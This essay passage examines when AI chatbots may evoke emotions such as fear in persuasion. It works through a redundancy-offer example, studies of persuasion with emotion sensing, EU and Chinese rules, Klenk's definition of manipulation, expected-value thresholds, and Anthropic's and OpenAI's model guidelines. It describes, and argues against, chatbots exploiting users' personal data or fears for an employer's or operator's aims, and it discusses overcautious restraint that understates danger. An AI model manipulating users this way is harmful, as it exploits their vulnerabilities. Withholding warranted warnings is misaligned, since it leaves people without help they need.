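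In their two conversations before learning about the sensing, participants rated the model 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position in 53 per cent of cases with the data and 26 per cent without. The study was small, and the model with the data also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model's inferences were correct.

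The model also asked fewer questions when it had the data. On average, 68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent without it. The researchers do not know whether this made the model more persuasive. If it did, being more assertive may have mattered more than any insight into the person's feelings. A fair adviser would have more reason to ask questions when the signals are ambiguous.

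This undermines the dilemma's conclusion. A persuader that knows too little to be fair may still know enough to exploit someone, so not telling a chatbot about Marta's savings would make its advice worse without reliably protecting her. But some personal information is dangerous in the wrong hands. Someone who knew that Marta had hidden a debt from her husband could pressure her more than any generic appeal could. For ordinary political and consumer persuasion, the evidence suggests that a system's aims matter more than how much it knows about the user, but nobody has tested this for decisions as important and personal as Marta's.

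### Limiting what a system learns and how it uses it

A chatbot could ask for a single fact when it needs one instead of building a full profile. As the savings example showed, one answer can be more useful than pages of notes. Collecting less also leaves less for someone else to steal or misuse. But the most informative fact may also be the most useful one to exploit. If a manipulator could learn only one thing about Marta, they might well choose her savings too.

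The system could also delete the answer once it is no longer needed. This would prevent a lender from using it next month to sell Marta an expensive loan, and the chatbot from combining it with later remarks about her health. The chatbot could still exploit the answer in the same conversation. But if it forgets how Marta felt on Monday, it cannot tell on Tuesday whether its warning frightened her, and an investigator may be unable to check whether it treated her fairly. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the answer until she has made her decision, unless she asks for it to be deleted sooner or kept longer.

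A ban on using personal information for sales or engagement would address the problem more directly, because the experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests that a chatbot's aim makes a large difference. If Marta mentions her savings to get advice about redundancy, the operator could use that information only to advise her. The ban would have to cover training as well as individual replies, since a model rewarded for keeping people online may learn to use what they tell it to keep them there. It would also have to cover inferences the model never writes down, such as the hidden estimate of a user's status that changed one chatbot's advice about flights to Hawaii.

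An auditor could test for violations by having the same invented users talk to the employer's chatbot with and without the employer's instructions. If the chatbot dwelt on the dangers of staying only when it had the instructions, the employer's aim would be the likely cause. The auditor should also measure what people believe and decide after using the chatbot, because checking its replies for manipulative language would not be enough. Shen and colleagues applied several existing detectors to their conversations and found that most scores had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs changed. The best correlation was 0.137.

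Users might protect themselves better if they could see their profiles. Marta could delete an entry about disliking her job, or correct one that listed six months' savings. But a list of facts would not show her how the chatbot had used them, and it might leave out guesses that exist only in the model's activations. It also would not reveal the employer's aim, which matters most on Farina's account of manipulation. A notice that the employer runs the chatbot and wants more staff to accept redundancy might help Marta more than seeing the whole profile.

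Even then, disclosure might change people's opinion of a persuader more than the persuader's influence on them. After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. But the researchers found no clear evidence that the sensing had less effect on attitudes. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity may explain the drop in ratings, and the sample was too small to rule out a change in attitudes. The researchers recommend letting users inspect how a system adapts to them and giving them a mode that really does not use the sensors. A chatbot with stored notes could similarly let Marta ask the same question with and without her profile and see which warnings disappeared.

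### What the law forbids and what it may require

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, where significant harm is likely.

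These conditions leave some of the cases in doubt. If a chatbot used the fact that Marta has only two months' savings to frighten her into an expensive mistake, a court would have to decide whether that counted as a specific economic situation under the law. Owen's longing to retire is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, although an employer could use it to get him to accept a poor offer. He would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, which covers lies more clearly than honest but one-sided appeals.

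The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as face or voice. It would therefore stop an employer's chatbot from inferring Marta's fear from her face on a video call, but not from her typed messages. Because faces reveal emotions poorly, the ban removes an unreliable source of evidence about what she feels, but it does not cover text, from which models infer emotions best.

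The EU's General Data Protection Regulation supports some of the other limits. It generally requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, not to use it for incompatible purposes, and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to see the data held about them. A company that collected details of Marta's savings to advise her on redundancy could not freely reuse them to sell her a loan.

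The knowledge that could help a provider manipulate a desperate user is also needed to protect her, because the provider must first notice that she is desperate. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed making such attention a duty. Its draft rules on human-like AI services would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The final rules followed in 2026 and may differ from the draft.

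A duty of this kind would not require a provider to judge whether an emotion fits. Marta's fear could be extreme and still fit her situation, or mild and misplaced. But the provider would end up with a record of which users were frightened, lonely or dependent, and that record could help someone exploit them. A law that requires the assessment therefore also needs to restrict what else the provider may do with the record.

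## What should an AI do when it cannot tell whether an emotion fits?

Even a chatbot whose operator only wants to help Marta has to reply to her message, and it often can't tell whether fear of staying fits her situation. It could frighten her anyway, only because frightened users tend to act before a deadline. Noggle's definition might not count this as manipulation, since the chatbot need not regard the fear as unfitting. Michael Klenk, the philosopher whose work Farina draws on, defines manipulation in a way that includes it.

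### Manipulation as careless influence

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk first argues that manipulation need not be hidden, contrary to a popular view. He uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, but her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike may hide nothing, and he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, but he still seems to manipulate her.

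Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if they

- aim to make a person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have to do, think or feel it.

Roughly, a manipulator would have chosen the same method even if that method had revealed no reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this indifference instead of using the earlier term, "carelessness", which wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy.

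Mike's case is less clear than Klenk suggests. If Janice's parents really will be sick with fear, Mike's remark gives her a reason to stay home. Whether he manipulates her then depends on whether he would have said it anyway.

Klenk does not think manipulation is always wrong. Parents often influence small children without showing them the reasons, because the children can't yet understand those reasons. Calling a chatbot's reply manipulative therefore doesn't settle whether the chatbot should have sent it. Unlike a small child, though, Marta can understand reasons, and she has asked for advice.

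### Fear that works and happens to fit

Suppose a chatbot tells Marta, "At 52 you may never find another job like this," because it learned in training that this sentence gets people to decide. The chatbot does not check her situation, but her fear happens to fit it.

On Klenk's account, this is still manipulative. He discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she expects them to win her the election. She would switch to bad arguments if those worked better. Similarly, the chatbot would have sent Marta the same sentence even if her fear had not fitted her situation.

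Marta may be no worse off than if a careful adviser had written the sentence, but the chatbot would also send it to Owen and frighten him without cause. Someone who hesitates to call the reply to Marta manipulative can still object to how the chatbot chose it. Klenk also defines only manipulative action, and leaves open what it takes for a person to have been manipulated.

Klenk would want an AI to do more than check whether an emotion fits. A voice assistant might establish that Marta's fear fits her situation and then evoke it with ominous music, which shows her no reasons for it. A chatbot that cannot tell whether her fear fits can still choose words to show her what would make the fear reasonable.

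Klenk doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, since he thinks most AI systems cannot comprehend causality. If he is right, every attempt a chatbot makes to influence someone is manipulative, and his definition of manipulation cannot separate good chatbots from bad ones. His later definition depends less on intentions. Under it, a video recommender designed to keep people watching is manipulative because the aim of revealing reasons does not explain what it recommends. If a developer rewarded a model for showing users the considerations relevant to their decisions, that aim could help explain the model's replies.

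But Klenk requires this aim to be decisive, and developers usually train models on a mixture of rewards. It is unclear how much weight the mixture could give users' approval before a model counted as indifferent. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

He suggests testing for manipulation by asking a counterfactual question, such as whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen its push messages even if the messages had revealed no reasons for being mindful. By his definition, the messages are manipulative if the answer is "yes", although he writes "no" in the paper, apparently by mistake.

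Such questions are hard to answer about people, but researchers can run a chatbot again with different facts. They could give it Marta's message with six years of savings instead of two months. If it still sent the alarming sentence, her savings did not explain its choice.

### A norm for evoking emotions

Philosophers of language have proposed norms for assertion, an act related to evoking emotion. Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert something only if they know it. A weaker norm requires only good reason to believe it. These norms would explain why it sounds odd to say, "It's raining, but I have no idea whether it is." It would be similarly odd for a chatbot to write, "You should be terrified of staying, but I have no idea whether staying is dangerous for you."

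This suggests that persuaders should evoke an emotion only if they know, or have good reason to believe, that it fits. Jack's treatment of Jill shows that the emotion must also bear on the decision.

Requiring an AI to have good reason to think an emotion fits is more practical than requiring it to know, which would be a very strict standard. Many philosophers think you don't know that your lottery ticket has lost until you hear the result, even if the odds against it are a million to one. By that standard, a chatbot that was 86 per cent sure that Marta's fear fitted should not evoke it, and human advisers should rarely evoke fear either.

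People rely on a persuader's emotional appeals much as they rely on assertions, even though some appeals, such as a photograph of a hungry child, assert nothing and so are neither true nor false. If an adviser's tone frightens Marta, she will probably assume that the adviser has seen a danger.

The norm is more plausible if it applies only to what the persuader adds to the relevant facts, such as vivid wording and repetition. Otherwise it might also seem to forbid honest answers, because plain facts can frighten people. If Marta asks what happens to staff who refuse the offer, the chatbot should tell her that they might later lose their jobs and get a smaller payment, whether or not it knows how afraid she should be. The line between the facts and what the persuader adds isn't sharp, because someone still has to choose which facts to mention first.

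A persuader can also satisfy the norm for bad reasons. An employer's chatbot with access to Marta's finances might know that her fear fits and evoke it only to get her signature. It would satisfy the norm because it knows the fear fits, but it would fail Klenk's test, which concerns why a persuader chooses its words. A good persuader therefore has to meet both requirements.

### How probable must fit be?

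How much reason is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let B be the benefit of evoking an emotion if it fits, H the harm if it does not, and p the probability that it fits. If restraint, meaning a plain reply without the appeal, has a value of zero, the expected value of evoking the emotion is

pB − (1 − p)H

This is greater than zero when

p > H / (B + H)

Suppose that needless fear does three times as much harm as fitting fear does good, because it could rush someone out of a secure job. With B = 1 and H = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent. In the earlier example, when the chatbot knew only that the user was 52, it estimated a 50 per cent chance that fear fitted. Evoking fear would then have an expected value of −1, so the chatbot should not do it. Once the user mentioned having two months of savings, the estimate rose to 86 per cent and the expected value to about 0.43, so the chatbot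 could appeal to fear.

The result depends heavily on the values chosen for B and H. If needless fear were nine times as harmful as fitting fear was useful, the threshold would be 90 per cent and the appeal would not meet it. A developer would probably have to choose these values in advance, although Marta is better placed to judge how much a needless scare would harm her.

Fear that fits the situation can still do harm. If a warning about the danger of staying pushed Marta to leave when leaving was more dangerous, B would be negative, and no probability that the fear fits would be high enough to justify the warning. The chatbot would have to tell her about both dangers.

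### What a question is worth

A chatbot with an estimate of 50 per cent could also ask a question, such as "Does your household depend on this salary?" Suppose 60 per cent of people whose situation the fear fits answer "yes", compared with 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 users, the answers would be:

| | Fear fits | Fear does not fit | Chance that it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 300 | 50 | 86% |
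| "No" | 200 | 450 | 31% |

If the chatbot evokes fear only in those who answer "yes", it gains 300 × 1 and loses 50 × 3, a net gain of 150, or 0.15 per user. Frightening no one would be worth 0, and frightening everyone would be worth −1 per user. Asking the question is therefore worth 0.15 per user, before subtracting any drawbacks of asking.

Asking users questions takes their time and reduces their privacy. It may also make them check advice less carefully, as people did after answering questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. If these drawbacks total less than 0.15, asking is better than either frightening everyone or holding back. Asking still leaves 50 people needlessly afraid, and 200 whose situation warrants fear receive no appeal.

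A question is useful to the chatbot only if some answer would change what it does. If 30 per cent of the people whose situation does not fit the fear also answered "yes", a "yes" would raise the estimate to only 67 per cent. The chatbot would then hold back whether the user answered "yes" or "no", so there would be no point in asking.

### How to word the reply

If the user doesn't answer, or wants advice straight away, the chatbot can make its appeal conditional: "If you depend on this income and have little saved, losing the job later with a smaller payment is a serious risk. If you could manage for years without it, the risk matters much less."

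To write this, the chatbot needs to know only how savings affect the danger in general. Marta and Owen each know their own savings, so they can tell which sentence applies to them. The wording also does well on Klenk's test if the chatbot chooses it to show users what would make fear reasonable.

Conditional appeals can fail if a frightened reader overlooks the "if". A persuader can also use a condition that almost everyone meets, as in "If you have bills to pay, you should be very worried." Some conditions are hard to judge, such as "if you would struggle to find another job". Marta might wrongly decide nobody would hire her at 52. A condition she can check, such as how many months her savings would last, is safer.

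Other practices can be combined with a conditional appeal:

| Practice | Sample wording | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State the facts plainly | "You have until Friday. Ask for written terms for this offer and for any later cuts." | the facts may all favour one option |
| Ask first | "How long could you manage without this salary?" | the question may itself frighten the user |
| Name the uncertainty | "I don't know how likely further cuts are. Your union may know more." | a vague disclaimer tells the user nothing |
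| Keep the intensity low | "Check this before you sign," instead of "You could lose everything." | the user may ignore a serious danger |

A milder appeal is an improvement only if reducing its strength reduces the harm more than the benefit. Suppose the strength *s* runs from 0 to 1, the benefit is Bs and the harm is Hs². The harm then grows faster than the benefit, as it might if slight worry costs little but panic leads to bad decisions. The best strength, up to the maximum of 1, is

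s = pB / (2(1 − p)H)

With B = 1 and H = 3, the best strength for the appeal is one-sixth when the chance of fit is 50 per cent and 1 when it is 86 per cent. If harm instead grew with strength at the same rate as benefit, even a mild appeal would do more harm than good at a 50 per cent chance of fit.

Needless fear does more harm when a choice is irreversible, because the user cannot undo a mistake made in fear. Someone who gives up her job in a panic, for example, may not be able to get it back. The appeal should therefore be milder in such cases. High stakes are more complicated, because they can increase both the harm of needless fear and the benefit of fear that fits.

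### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, lists "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant" among the legitimate ways to change people's beliefs and actions. Accuracy resembles fit, and requiring relevance would rule out Jack's use of Jill's anxiety about layoffs.

"Accurate" could mean that the emotion must fit or only that the claims behind it must be true. Under the second reading, a chatbot could frighten Owen with true statistics about unemployment. However, Anthropic also forbids Claude from creating false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implicature, which limits how far it could do this.

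Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes, to be calibrated, and to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant. The rule about emotional appeals requires them to be accurate, but it sets no similar standard for what Claude must believe or what evidence it needs before making one. This leaves open what Claude should do when there is a 50 per cent chance that the emotion fits.

Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to weigh potential harms by considering their probability, severity and reversibility, and how many people they would affect. Probability, severity and reversibility could all help set a threshold like the one above. Anthropic also gives the example of a patient who wants to explore a diagnosis without hearing the odds that a treatment will work, and suggests that Claude may need to find out gently what the patient wants to know. Claude might need to do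 the same with someone who has just received a redundancy offer.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) committed to not letting them be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It also told the models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This resembles the idea that a question is worth asking if the answer could change what the chatbot does.

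OpenAI has since revised the document several times. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the false claim about payments that Marta heard from her colleague, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 update, which reorganised the guidance around five values. These include honesty about uncertainty and attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

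One example in the new version resembles the redundancy case. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. A chatbot could similarly tell Owen, "I'm assuming that a steady income matters most to you, because you mentioned your rent," and he could reply that he wants to retire.

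Stating its assumptions helps when a model is unsure what a user wants, but a chatbot can understand Marta's goals perfectly and still not know how likely her employer is to cut jobs. None of these principles specifies how likely fear must be to fit before a model evokes it, or what the model should do if the user doesn't answer its questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

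Leaving the threshold to a model's judgement can help in new situations, which rules often fail to anticipate. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules for this reason, though it concedes that rules make violations easier to identify. Without a stated threshold, an outsider who finds that a chatbot frightened Owen will have trouble showing that it should have held back. But a written rule would not guarantee good behaviour. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

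### When restraint does harm

The threshold calculation set the value of a plain reply at zero, but a plain reply also influences people. If Marta describes the offer and the chatbot calmly lists its terms, she may conclude there is nothing to worry about. The order of the terms may affect her too. A chatbot that usually warns people about serious dangers is especially likely to reassure them when it gives no warning.

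Suppose a calm reply does a harm of C to users whose situation warrants fear. The threshold then becomes

p > H / (B + C + H)

If C is 3, the threshold falls from 75 to 43 per cent, so frightening everyone becomes better than frightening no one in the 50 per cent case, with an average value per user of −1 rather than −1.5. Asking the question about the household's income and evoking fear only in those who answer "yes" is better than either, at −0.45. The harm done by restraint raises the value of the question from 0.15 to 0.55.

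Training a model to hold back whenever it is in doubt could also be a mistake. Anthropic warns that narrow rules can affect a model's wider behaviour. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, which might teach a model to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. A rule against ever alarming users might have a similar effect. Anthropic also rejects help that is "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" and criticises answers kept vague to placate people.

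Restraint is most dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a woman writes that one side of her husband's face has suddenly drooped and his speech is slurred, and asks whether to book a doctor's appointment. These can be symptoms of a stroke. A chatbot might calmly reply that the symptoms have several possible causes and that she may wish to seek medical advice. This could all be true, but it would understate the danger, and she might wait until morning to get help.

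If alarming her does 50 times as much good when the fear fits as harm when it doesn't, alarm is justified when the chance that the fear fits is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The symptoms easily clear that threshold. Her fear may fit even if he turns out not to have had a stroke, because a substantial chance of one is itself a danger.

The chatbot also needs to know much less about her than about Marta, because a stroke is dangerous for almost anyone, whatever their savings or plans. The chatbot should tell her, "Call an ambulance now. These could be signs of a stroke, and every minute counts." Any questions about his other symptoms can wait until she has called.
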